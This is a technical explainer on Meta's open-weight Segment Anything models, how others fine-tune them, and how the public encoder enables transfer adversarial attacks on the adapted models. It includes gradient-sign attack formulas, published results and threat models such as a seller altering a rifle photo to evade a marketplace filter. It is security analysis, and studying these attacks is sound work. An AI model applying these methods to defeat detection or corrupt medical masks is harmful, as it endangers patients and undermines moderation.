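# The Segment Anything Model as open weights: security risks for the models adapted from it

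## What SAM is, what Meta released, and how others adapt it

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a family of models from Meta that outline objects in images and videos. This task is segmentation, and its output is a mask, a grid that marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. Meta published the first SAM in April 2023 and the latest version, SAM 3.1, in March 2026. It released each version with open weights, meaning trained parameters that the public can download.

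Many people take SAM's public checkpoint as a base model and train it further for one job, such as outlining tumours in scans or roads in satellite images. The resulting adapted model usually keeps most of the weights Meta trained, which saves a great deal of work. It also means that anyone can download a model closely related to the adapted one, even though the adapted model's maker may think of it as private.

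Older segmentation models assign every pixel in an image to a class from a fixed list, such as person, bicycle and road. The first SAM has no such list and instead returns a mask for whatever the user clicks on, such as a cyclist's yellow shirt. The click is called a prompt, and the task is called promptable segmentation. A prompt can also be a box around the object or a rough mask, and since SAM 3 it can be a short phrase such as "yellow shirt".

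A single click is ambiguous. A click on the logo on a cyclist's shirt could mean the logo, the shirt or the cyclist. In *Segment Anything*, the paper that introduced SAM, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) required only that the model return a reasonable mask for at least one of the candidates. SAM produces three masks for a single click, each with a confidence score, because three levels (whole, part and subpart) are often enough for nested objects.

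### From a click to a mask

SAM has three parts. The image encoder is a large neural network that turns the picture into an array of numbers, the feature embedding. The prompt encoder turns the click, box or rough mask into numbers too. The mask decoder, a small network, combines the two. With x for the image and p for the prompt:

mask = D( E(x), P(p) )

Here E is the image encoder, P the prompt encoder and D the mask decoder.

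In the first SAM, the encoder reduces a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or about a million numbers. A click becomes a vector of 256 numbers, which is the sum of a code for its location and a learned vector that marks it as foreground (part of the object) or background (not part of it). A box becomes two such vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right.

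The decoder passes information back and forth between the prompt vectors and the grid, in two rounds, and then enlarges the grid to 256 × 256. From the prompt side it also computes one short vector, w. The score at grid position u, where the features are F(u), is a dot product:

a(u) = w · F(u)

A position is inside the mask if its score is positive. A sigmoid function converts the score to a probability, so a score of zero becomes one half.

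The embedding E(x) depends only on the image. The image encoder computes it once per image, before any click, and every prompt reuses it. Mintun and colleagues chose this design for speed. Once the embedding exists, the prompt encoder and decoder take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, and the decoder needs less than 1% of the image encoder's compute. But the design also means that damage to the embedding can spoil every mask the decoder computes from it, wherever the user clicks.

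### SAM 2, SAM 3 and SAM 3.1

Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, extended the task to video. A user clicks on the cyclist in one frame, and SAM 2 follows the cyclist through the rest. To do this it keeps a memory bank, which holds features from a number of recent frames and from the frames where the user gave a prompt, along with the masks for those frames. As *SAM 2++* (2025), a later paper on tracking, sets out, the embedding of a new frame does not go straight to the decoder. An attention step A first mixes it with the contents of the bank, B:

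mask at time t = D( A( E(xₜ), Bₜ ), P(p) )

After each frame, a memory encoder stores the new mask and features in the bank, so a wrong mask in one frame can affect later ones until that mask drops out of the queue or the user corrects it with another click. SAM 2 also predicts whether the object is visible, since it may be hidden in some frames, as when a cyclist passes behind a van. On a single image, the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM, though with a different, faster encoder.

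SAM 3, from November 2025, added text prompts (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). Given a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", it returns a separate mask for every striped cat in the picture. The user can also draw a box around one example to get all the others like it. SAM 3 therefore needs an object detector, which finds and boxes every instance of something, as well as the part that draws outlines. The detector starts from a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which can identify one candidate object.

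The detector splits the question of what is in the picture from the question of where it is. One extra component, the presence token, estimates whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Each query then only has to judge whether its own candidate matches, on the assumption that the concept is there somewhere. The final score is a product:

score of query i = p(i matches | concept present) × p(concept present)

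Suppose a query detects a cat with a score of 0.9. If the presence score is 0.95, the product is about 0.86 and the cat passes a threshold of 0.5. If the presence score falls to 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the cat disappears from the output. That is sensible when the image has no cats, but it also means that one score for the whole image can remove all the detections.

*CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a paper on telling competing concepts apart, summarizes SAM 3's mask prediction as σ(φ(I, s)), where φ takes an image I and a phrase s, and the sigmoid σ converts its output into a probability for each pixel. Within φ, the image encoder still runs without the prompt, and a separate "fusion" stage adds the phrase afterwards. The same encoder feeds SAM 3's video tracker, which is based on SAM 2's.

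SAM 3.1 is mainly a faster version of SAM 3. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), SAM 3 needed a separate pass for every object it tracked in a video, while SAM 3.1 handles up to 16 objects in one pass. For videos with a medium number of objects, this raises throughput from 16 to 32 frames per second on one high-end graphics processor. Meta offers SAM 3.1 as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3.

The name "SAM" covers at least three image encoders: a plain vision transformer in the first version, a multi-scale one called Hiera in SAM 2, and Meta's Perception Encoder in SAM 3. Anyone asking how close an adapted model is to "public SAM" has to specify which version they mean.

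### What each release contained

Open-weight releases vary in what they include besides the weights. Inference code is enough to run the model. Training or fine-tuning code makes the model much easier to change, and training data lets outsiders examine what it learned from.

| Release | Weights | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, April 2023 | Yes | Inference code and example notebooks | SA-1B, for research use: 11 million images with 1.1 billion automatic masks |
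| SAM 2, 2024 | Yes | Training code and code for the online demo | SA-V: 50,900 videos with 35.5 million masks |
| SAM 3, November 2025 | Yes, after an access request | Inference and fine-tuning code | SA-Co evaluation sets only |
| SAM 3.1, March 2026 | Yes, after sharing contact details | Updated SAM 3 code | No new dataset |

Meta's first release of SAM was incomplete, despite the size of its dataset, SA-1B. The code repository's description, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists inference code, checkpoints and notebooks but no training code. Meta also withheld about 10 million masks that human annotators had helped to make, and the photo captions, which the image provider did not allow it to publish. SAM generated all the masks in the public dataset.

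SAM 2 is the most open of the four, with weights, training code and a training dataset all under permissive licences. For SAM 3, Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) lists the weights, an evaluation dataset and the research paper. Carion and colleagues put the model's size at 848 million parameters in the code repository's notes, which list three evaluation sets, two of images and one of videos. Neither source lists the main training set, which has 5.2 million images and 4 million distinct phrases. Outsiders can therefore test how SAM 3 behaves but can't inspect most of its training data.

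SAM 3 is also the first version for which Meta restricts downloads of the weights. Users must give their name, date of birth, country and affiliation and accept Meta's own licence, which replaces the standard Apache 2.0 licence of the first two models. This gives Meta a record of who downloaded the files but does little to stop them from spreading. The *SAM 3.1* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face already lists 12 fine-tuned versions by others and 7 compressed ones.

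### How people adapt it

Meta designed SAM to work without further training, and on everyday photographs it often does. Meta reports that SAM 3 struggles with terms that need expert knowledge, such as "platelet", and with unusual kinds of medical and scientific imagery, but that it adapts quickly when fine-tuned (trained further) on a small number of labelled examples. These two findings explain most of the demand for adapted models.

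People who adapt SAM usually keep its image encoder, because an ordinary laboratory could not afford to train one. Mintun and colleagues trained theirs on 256 graphics processors. Adapters leave the encoder's weights unchanged or modify them to some degree, then retrain the mask decoder, which is small and takes little compute to train, to produce the masks the new task needs. Meta did something similar within SAM 3, where it trained the detector, then froze the shared encoder and trained the tracker on top.

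What varies is how far the encoder itself may change.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it allows the model to adapt most closely to the new task. It also needs the most memory, produces a complete new copy of the model for each task, and can erase general abilities the base model had if the dataset is small.

Adapters are small extra layers between the existing ones. An adapter takes the features h at some point in the network, squeezes them into a narrower vector, applies a simple non-linear function φ, expands the result and adds it back:

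h′ = h + U φ(V h)

Training updates only the matrices U and V and leaves the original weights as Meta released them. The extra layers remain in the model when it runs.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the layers where they are and adds a correction to their weight matrices. For an original matrix W, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The width they share is the rank, r. For a matrix of 1,024 × 1,024, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 numbers. LoRA with r = 16 trains 2 × 16 × 1,024 = 32,768, or about 3%. After training, the developer can add BA into W once and for all, and the model then runs exactly like the original, with no extra parts.

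In September 2026 the company Feyn released MultiMatte, a model that removes the background from a photograph and keeps the object the user names. Hichri and Nigam (2026) made it from SAM 3 by adding rank-16 LoRA matrices, a small set of trained numbers, to every major part of the model, including the part that reads text. They trained for 14,000 steps on 19,953 images. SAM 3 marks each pixel as in or out, which works badly for hair or anything translucent. MultiMatte gives each pixel a degree of opacity instead.

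Training MultiMatte updated 19.49 million parameters, or 2.27% of the 860 million that Feyn gives as SAM 3's total (2.30% using Meta's figure of 848 million). On DIS-VD, a set of high-resolution test images, MultiMatte's S-measure was 0.901, a large improvement over SAM 3's 0.667. The S-measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when subjects are complete and their shapes are accurate.

The 2.27% figure counts only the numbers Hichri and Nigam trained, and it doesn't mean that the other 97.73% of the model is unchanged. The 19.49 million numbers they trained are the entries of the small matrices B and A, but the product BA is as large as W. They merged these products into the weights they released, so nearly every weight in the layers they targeted may differ from Meta's.

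The other problem is that behaviour does not change in proportion to the count. The same 2.27% raised the score by 0.244 on one of Feyn's twelve test sets and by 0.039 on another. Part of the gap on DIS-VD is also unrelated to the weights, since those scores come from runs in which neither model was given the name of the object to find. Naming the object adds 0.150 to SAM 3's score without any training, and 0.036 to MultiMatte's. SAM 3 then scores roughly 0.82 and MultiMatte 0.94, which is about half the original gap.

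None of this shows that MultiMatte's encoder differs greatly from SAM 3's, either, because the improvement could come largely from the decoder. Testing this would require running both encoders on the same images and comparing their feature embeddings, and Hichri and Nigam don't report doing so. This comparison is the one that matters for security, because an attacker who holds the public encoder wants to know how much of it remains in the adapted one.

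### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong output. If someone changed the photograph of the cyclist this way, it would look the same to a person, but SAM's mask for the shirt could cover half the road or nothing at all.

A digital image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. "Slightly" means that none of these numbers changes by more than a set limit, called the perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 10, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. This budget is about 4% of the full range (10/255), and some papers write it as 0.039 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The budget is a convention and only a rough guide to what people notice, because the same change could show as faint mottling in a clear sky but be invisible in gravel.

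The standard way to find a harmful change within the budget is to run the machinery of training in reverse. During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make L smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make L larger. The gradient of L with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction for every pixel value: up or down, whichever increases the error. The attacker takes a small step of size α in that direction and repeats:

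x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y) ) )

Here f is the model with its prompt, y is the correct mask, and "sign" reduces each gradient entry to its direction, +1 or −1. "Clip" keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. This is the iterated gradient-sign step, and a common version is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

With ε = 10 and α = 2, the red value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126, 128 and 130 if the gradient is positive every time, and then stays at 130 because Clip allows no more. If the gradient becomes negative along the way, the value goes back down. All the other values in the image go through the same process at the same time.

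Why should changes of 4% do any real damage? Because there are so many of them and they all push the same way. A 1,024 × 1,024 colour image has n = 3,145,728 values. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i, then moving every value by ε in its worst direction raises the loss by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Random noise of the same strength pushes some values in the direction the attacker wants and others in the opposite direction, so most of its effect cancels. In the simplest case, where all the gradients are equally large, the deliberate change has √n times the effect of typical noise, here about 1,770 times. Real gradients are uneven and real networks are not linear, so the true factor will differ and will usually be smaller. But the calculation explains why a model can work well despite camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change that looks no worse, and why random noise is a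 poor test of how a model handles adversarial examples.

The gradient in the formula comes from the model's weights. Someone without the target's weights needs another way to get it, and a public base model is useful for this.

### Scoring a mask

To say how much damage a change does, researchers compare masks. The two usual scores both measure overlap. For a predicted mask A and a correct mask B:

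IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in at least one)

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both) / (pixels in A + pixels in B)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the correct mask is a block 2 pixels high and 3 wide, and the predicted mask is the same block shifted one pixel to the right. Each block has 6 pixels. They share 4 and together cover 8, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5 and the Dice score is 8/12, about 0.67. Both scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and for a single mask IoU converts to Dice by the formula Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The Dice score is therefore never lower than the IoU for the same mask, and one paper's Dice shouldn't be compared directly with another's IoU.

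Size also matters a lot. Shifting a 200 × 300 pixel block by the same single pixel still leaves the IoU above 0.99.

mIoU is the mean IoU, but papers calculate the mean differently. Mintun and colleagues average over all objects in a dataset and then over 23 datasets, while others average over classes, so it helps to check which mean a paper uses. The score also depends on the prompt. In one of Mintun and colleagues' tests, on the clothing of people whom annotators perceived as feminine, the first SAM's mIoU without any attack was 76.3 (out of 100) with one click and 90.7 with three. It is therefore hard to judge an attack's effect unless the clean and attacked scores used the same prompts.

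An average can also hide a complete failure on one object. If nine objects in a scan score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0, the mIoU is still a respectable-looking 0.855. Whether that result is acceptable depends on what the tenth object was.

### What a wrong mask can cost

The harm from a segmentation error depends on the use. Meta uses SAM 3 in Facebook Marketplace to show shoppers how a lamp or a table would look in their own room, and a ragged edge on the lamp does no harm. Errors matter more when the model is used to protect privacy. Meta's public demo site for SAM has templates for pixelating faces and licence plates, and if the model misses a face, that face stays visible.

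Scientific users may not notice a model's errors. Meta worked with two conservation groups on a dataset of more than 10,000 camera-trap videos, with a mask for every animal in each frame. A model that regularly missed one species in videos like these could distort a population count, and the error could go unnoticed if nobody checked the individual frames. Errors in maps could go unnoticed too. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tests SAM 3 on remote sensing images, where a single pass may cover more ground than a person would check by eye.

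Medicine was among the first fields to adapt SAM, and by January 2024 there was enough work for a survey, *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (2024). If a doctor relies on a mask to measure a tumour, an outline that is too small could make a growing tumour look stable. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described University of Pittsburgh work that uses Meta's vision models in assistive robotics. A robot that helps a disabled person may act on a mask within a fraction of a second, before anyone can look at it.

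## Who could attack an adapted model, and what the public weights give them

An adversarial example does harm only if someone wants the model to make an error, can work out how to change the image to cause it, and can get the changed image to the model. A threat model records these conditions for a particular system as the attacker's aim, knowledge and access. SAM's public weights give an attacker a great deal of knowledge but no access, which is often harder to get.

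### Aim, knowledge and access

An attacker may want the model to miss an object, to outline one that isn't there, or just to produce useless masks. Useless masks are the easiest to get. The attacker only has to push the image's features far from where they should be, in any direction. With E for the image encoder and δ for a change within the perturbation budget:

make ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ as large as possible

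The double bars measure the distance between two feature embeddings. An attacker who wants a particular result has to move the features to a particular place, such as the features of some other image t:

make ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ as small as possible

A targeted attack must produce a specific error chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. Most attacks through public encoders are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) does not describe any earlier targeted attack designed to work on every model built from the encoder, regardless of the model's task.

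An attacker may know about the base model, the task, the training data and the adapted weights, or only some of these. For example, a hospital might announce that it uses SAM to outline tumours but keep its scans and adapted weights private.

The attacks available also depend on the attacker's access. Someone who can edit the image file can set every pixel value exactly, as the gradient-sign method assumes. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of a camera usually needs something more conspicuous, such as a printed patch, because lighting, angle and noise alter the pixel values. Others can only send images to the model and see the results, though on a website that accepts uploads, the same person can also edit the file.

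### Four ways to compute the attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main cost | What the defender might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The adapted weights | Getting hold of them | The theft, if there was one |
| Query | Permission to send many images and see the results | Thousands of queries or more | A stream of nearly identical images |
| Transfer from a similar model | Similar data and knowledge of the task | Collecting data and training an imitation | Nothing until the image arrives |
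| Transfer from the public base model | The public weights | Less than a second of computing per image | Nothing until the image arrives |

A white-box attack is the strongest because the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradient. Some developers publish their weights, as Feyn did for MultiMatte, so anyone can attack their models this way. The owner of a phone or other device can also try to extract a model stored on it.

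Query attacks don't need the model's weights, but they are slow. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, ran an early query method called ZOO against a face recognition model. It succeeded 76% of the time and used 1,036,800 queries, which would take twelve days at one query per second. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, say that query attacks usually take thousands of queries, which they consider enough to make the attacks conspicuous.

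An attacker can also train an imitation of the target and use it as the surrogate model. This may be more practical than Xia and colleagues suggest. They consider it impractical when the target's data is private and the base model is large, but training with LoRA or adapters takes fairly little compute, and public data exists for many tasks. The medical model in Xia and colleagues' tests outlines organs in a public dataset of 3,779 abdominal CT scans, and anyone with that dataset could train a similar model.

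The last option is to skip the imitation and use public SAM itself. Xia and colleagues did this with a budget of ε = 10, attacking a medical model whose developers had adapted SAM's encoder with LoRA and completely retrained the decoder. Images altered with their method, UMI-GRAT, lowered the model's mean Dice score from 81.88 to 5.22 (out of 100). The method took 0.36 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, after a one-off preparation stage using 20,000 ordinary images. A standard gradient-sign method with no preparation took 0.32 seconds and lowered the score to 40.83, so someone who only knows how to run existing code could still halve the score.

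*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on satellite images. The attack uses SAM's encoder and about 40 images from SAM's training set. On a model adapted to map roads, the attack cut recall, the share of real roads the model finds, from 67.9% to 20.0%.

In both studies, the attackers knew nothing about the target model's weights, but they could edit the exact file it would read.

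### Why private data and weights don't hide the encoder

Keeping an adapted model on a private server prevents white-box attacks. But *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a conference talk listed by InfoconDB, warned that this can create a false sense of security, because attackers can use open-source models instead.

An adapted SAM computes its mask as D′(E′(x), P′(p)), where the primes mark parts that further training may have changed. Suppose the developer kept Meta's released encoder unchanged, so that E′ = E. The new decoder D′ may be secret, but its only inputs are E(x) and the encoded prompt. If an attacker changes x until its embedding equals that of another image t, the decoder will return the mask it would have returned for t with the same prompt, whatever its weights or training data.

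If training did change the encoder, write h for the difference, so that E′(x) = E(x) + h(x). An attack then moves the adapted model's features by

E′(x + δ) − E′(x) = [ E(x + δ) − E(x) ] + [ h(x + δ) − h(x) ]

The attacker can calculate the first bracket from the public weights. The private data and weights affect only the second. To protect the model, the second bracket would have to cancel most of the first. Ordinary fine-tuning has no particular tendency to do that, since it rewards accurate masks on clean images. However, the new decoder might not rely on the features that the attacker damaged, and the larger h is, the less the attacker can predict.

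By the same reasoning, an attacker might be able to make a model miss a tumour. They could set t to the same scan with the tumour edited out, then search for a small change that gives the original scan the edited one's features. Xia and colleagues and Qin and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so how well this would work on an adapted SAM is an open question.

### Attacks through pre-trained models before SAM

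The argument about unchanged layers comes from research on image classifiers. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied transfer learning, in which a developer builds a "student" model by copying most layers of a public "teacher" model and training the rest on a new task. Their attacker had the teacher's weights but not the student's. The attacker altered a photograph of one person until the features the teacher computed from it resembled those of another person. The changes were too slight for the researchers to see, and the process took about two minutes per pair of images.

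They built four students, copying a different number of layers depending on what worked best for each task:

| Student's task | Layers copied and left unchanged | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The more the developer retrained, the less often the attack worked, but the tasks, teachers and budgets also differed, so retraining doesn't account for all of the drop. Full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. In another test, Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model by following the tutorial for PyTorch, a popular software library, and the targeted attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. They think the short training at a low learning rate had barely moved the weights. Judging the risk to a fully fine-tuned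 model therefore requires knowing how far its weights moved.

Wang and colleagues computed ordinary white-box adversarial examples against the whole teacher model, targeting its final output. Fewer than 0.3% fooled any of the students, because each student had a new final layer and different classes. *Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of models in Android apps, reports a similar failure. The pattern appears again in Qin and colleagues' road test of SAM, where an attack on the complete public model left recall at 47.1%, while a basic attack on the encoder alone lowered it to 34.1%. The encoder is the better surrogate because adapted models inherit it.

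Rezaei and Liu showed how to get past a face recognition system without a picture of the target or any knowledge of whom the system recognizes. Starting from a blank image, they used the public teacher model to find inputs that make one of its output features very large and keep the others near zero. The adapted model then gives a very high score to any class with a large final-layer weight for that feature. A system trained to recognize five people matched 87.8% of these images to one of them with over 99% confidence, with one query per image.

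A developer who checks the feature values can easily catch the attack images. The largest value Rezaei and Liu observed among normal faces was about 47, while they aimed for 1,000 in their attack images. When they aimed for 50, the attack almost never worked. The attack also relies on a layer that chooses among fixed classes, which SAM does not have.

These attacks create each adversarial image separately. In *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) instead looked for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. They computed it on the public model by raising the activity of its early layers, which respond to features most tasks need, such as lines and edges. They used no information about the later task and tested the pattern on ten tasks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studied the same set-up for vision transformers,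 the architecture used in the first SAM's encoder.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assumed that the attacker knew neither the later task nor the data used to train the public encoder. They trained a small network to generate a single pattern that shifts many images' features away from normal, mainly by altering fine texture. With changes limited to ε = 10, the attack's average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% across encoders trained with fourteen methods. They report that it still worked well after full fine-tuning. They counted any error as a success, and such untargeted attacks are much harder to stop, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the flower result above.

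They also made a visible patch that covers 3% of the image, which succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. A patch is more realistic for an attacker who can change only the scene. In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, a square patch would be about 177 pixels wide, a plausible size for a sign held up to a robot's camera. In a satellite image of one square kilometre, it would have to cover 30,000 square metres, or about four football pitches. Zhou and colleagues pasted their patches into image files, so their results don't show how well a printed patch works. Their targets were also small networks that classify or retrieve images rather than segment them. Xia and colleagues were the first to test whether the public SAM alone is enough to attack segmentation models adapted from it.

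### Can an outsider tell which base model a product uses?

Often the developer says so. Feyn, for example, names SAM 3 as MultiMatte's base. If the developer says nothing, a few queries may be enough to find out, as Wang and colleagues showed for classifiers. A student with only a new last layer computes its class scores as

S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T is the teacher's public part, and W and B are the new layer's weights and constants. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues prepared images that make T(x) almost zero. If the guess is right, the output is close to B, whose values are nearly equal for all classes. If it is wrong, a few classes score much higher than the others, as they do for ordinary pictures.

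They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when one value dominates. Across seven students, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The test also distinguished two releases of the same Google model, but it failed when the developer had retrained more than the last layer. Adapted SAMs usually have a retrained decoder and return masks, so this test would not work on them as it stands.

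A cruder test might work. The attacker could prepare one image against each public SAM encoder, submit them all, and see which one does the most damage. There are few candidates, and a wrong guess may still do some harm. Xia and colleagues used the standard method to attack the smallest of the first SAM's three sizes, then gave the same images to the two larger ones. The mIoU (out of 100) was about 5 on the attacked model and 24 and 35 on the others. They don't give the clean scores, but the gap suggests that the exact checkpoint matters. Hiding the base model's name therefore makes an attack somewhat harder and perhaps less effective, but it is weak protection for a service that accepts anyone's images.

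### A hospital tool and an upload service

A hospital might adapt SAM to outline tumours in CT scans, with a tool that reads only scans from the hospital's own scanner and shows the results only to its doctors. An online marketplace, by contrast, might use an adapted SAM to find banned goods, such as weapons, in the photographs that sellers upload. In this example, both keep their adapted weights and training data private.

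| | Hospital tool | Upload service |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | An insider, or an intruder on the network | Any seller with an account |
| Aim | A missed tumour, or unreliable masks | A banned item that the model misses |
| Can they edit the file? | Only somewhere between the scanner and the tool | Yes, it is their own photograph |
| Can they change the scene? | Hardly | Yes |
| White-box attack | Requires stolen weights | Requires stolen weights |
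| Query attack | Outsiders can't send queries | Possible, but thousands of uploads stand out |
| Transfer from a similar model | Outsiders can prepare it but not deliver it | Possible, given similar photographs |
| Transfer from public SAM | Outsiders can prepare it but not deliver it | Possible with a single upload |

An outsider who wants to attack the hospital can download SAM, guess the task and prepare a pattern that might ruin the tool's masks. But they can't get the pattern to the tool, because they can't send it an image, and a sticker on a patient's skin can't set the pixel values in the part of a scan that shows the inside of the body.

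The attack requires someone who can change files on their way from the scanner to the tool, such as an employee, an intruder or a supplier whose software handles the scans. That person could also swap two patients' scans or edit the finished outline, so SAM's public weights add little to the damage an attacker can do. The weights mainly help the attacker hide the tampering, because the altered scan still looks normal to a doctor and the bad outline looks like the model's own mistake.

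This changes if the hospital starts accepting scans from elsewhere, for example on a disc a patient brings from another clinic. The tool then reads files that strangers have handled, as an upload service does.

The marketplace has no such barrier. A seller can alter a photograph of a rifle on a home computer and upload it once without the upload looking unusual. An untargeted attack is enough, because almost any large error in the mask could hide the rifle. The main obstacle is the site's own processing, since shrinking or recompressing photographs before the model reads them would change the pixel values and might weaken the attack. The seller can try again, but each attempt makes the uploads look more like a query attack.

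Other services pay out when their model detects something. Someone who wants an insurer's model to find roof damage that isn't there, for example, needs a believable false object in the right place. The published attacks through public SAM don't offer that kind of control, and ordinary photo editing might be easier.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In the experiments on adapted SAMs described here, Xia and colleagues and Qin and colleagues attacked research models on public datasets. Neither team tested a product in use or reported a real attack on one. Their results show how much damage an altered image can do once it reaches the model, but not how often anyone tries such an attack. A real attack could be hard to recognize afterwards, because models also produce bad masks when nobody attacks them.

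Wang and colleagues tested models closer to real products, though these were classifiers. They followed the official tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch, built a model with each, and attacked those that kept every pretrained layer but the last. The attacks succeeded 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. Google also advertised customers who had deployed models using its transfer-learning service, which could have helped an attacker find victims. Wang and colleagues did not attack those customers' models, for ethical reasons.

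## Attacks on SAM as released: one prompt, any prompt, any image

Anyone who uses SAM as Meta released it is running public weights. An attacker who knows which version they run can download the same model, compute its gradients and test each altered image before using it, so every attack can be white-box. The attacker may still not know the user's prompt or which image the user will give the model, but since 2023 researchers have found ways to attack SAM without knowing either.

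### No label to flip

A classifier gives an image a label, so an attack on it succeeds when the label changes, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The first SAM and SAM 2 return a score for each pixel instead of a label, so an attack on them usually counts as successful when the mask disappears, which happens when every score on the object turns negative.

The other difference is that an attacker has to finish altering the image before the user prompts SAM by clicking on it. A change that removes the mask for a click on the cyclist's shirt might not affect the mask for a click on the wheel.

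Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, published the first attack on SAM about a month after its release. They began with the easiest case, in which the attacker knows the click. With a(u) for the score at pixel u, the attack changes the image to make this sum as small as possible:

L = Σ ( max( a(u), −10 ) + 10 )²

The target is −10 because background pixels usually score around that value. A pixel with a score of 6 adds 16² = 256 to the sum, so the attack puts the most weight on pixels that score highest as part of the mask. A pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. Without the "max", a pixel at −15 would add 25, and the attack would needlessly raise it back to −10.

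With ε = 8 and ten steps, the average IoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack was 0.0487. It was 0.1639 without the cut-off and 0.4807 with one large step instead of ten. Without an attack, the score would be 1 because the two masks would be identical. In studies that compare SAM's masks with human-drawn ones, the score without an attack is lower, often 0.6 or 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues also made SAM produce masks they chose, including a circle, a square and a cow-shaped mask on a photograph of a dog. They show these only as examples, and some have stray specks around them. Still, the examples suggest that an attacker who knows the click can make the public model outline something that isn't there.

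They then computed the attack with some clicks and tested it with others. When they computed it with a single click, the IoU for a new click was 0.4234, so much of the mask survived. The IoU fell to 0.1247 with 100 clicks and 0.0971 with 400. An attacker who doesn't know the click can therefore compensate by computing the attack over more clicks, although going from 100 to 400 gains little.

### Any click on the object

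Often the attacker knows where the object is but not where the user will click. The seller who wants to hide a rifle from an online marketplace is in this position. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, designed an attack for it. The attacker draws a rectangle around the object, places a regular grid of N clicks inside it, and minimizes the average of Attack-SAM's loss over the grid:

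make (1/N) × [ L(p₁) + L(p₂) + … + L(p_N) ] as small as possible

In their tests, the rectangle was a third of the image's width and height. They attacked the smallest of the first SAM's three sizes, then clicked at random inside the rectangle. At ε = 8, the mIoU with the original masks was 1.52 (out of 100) for the grid and 4.28 for Attack-SAM, which was aimed at the centre of the rectangle. The grid made little difference at this budget but a large one at ε = 2, where the mIoU was 2.99 for the grid and 20.56 for the single click.

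The grid attack was much weaker on a model other than the one used to compute it. On the largest SAM, the mIoU after the attack was still 40.75 at ε = 8. To make the attack transfer better, Shen and colleagues borrowed a method from attacks on classifiers. Before each step, it makes several copies of the image, adds random noise, and randomly strengthens or weakens their coarse shapes and fine textures. It then computes a step for each copy and averages them. Models differ in which details they rely on, so a change that works on all the copies is less tied to one model. This version lowered the largest SAM's mIoU to 9.34.

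They also tried it on four families of models that other developers derived from SAM or built to do the same job. They computed every attack on the smallest SAM, with ε = 8:

| Model | mIoU after the attack |
|---|---|
| HQ-SAM, small / medium / large | 2.61 / 22.60 / 29.50 |
| EfficientSAM, smaller / larger | 7.75 / 11.62 |
| FastSAM, small / large | 25.74 / 55.38 |
| MobileSAM | 57.01 |

*Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* (2026) describes HQ-SAM as adding layers for finer outlines while freezing SAM's original parameters. The small HQ-SAM therefore contains the same encoder that Shen and colleagues attacked, which probably explains its score of 2.61. MobileSAM, which has its own, much smaller encoder, was least affected by the attack.

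EfficientSAM's low scores are hard to interpret. The larger model scored 11.80 at ε = 2 and 11.38 at ε = 16, but an attack with eight times the budget should lower the score more than that. Shen and colleagues don't give scores for these models on clean images. Something other than the attack, such as a mismatch with the reference masks, may be keeping the scores low.

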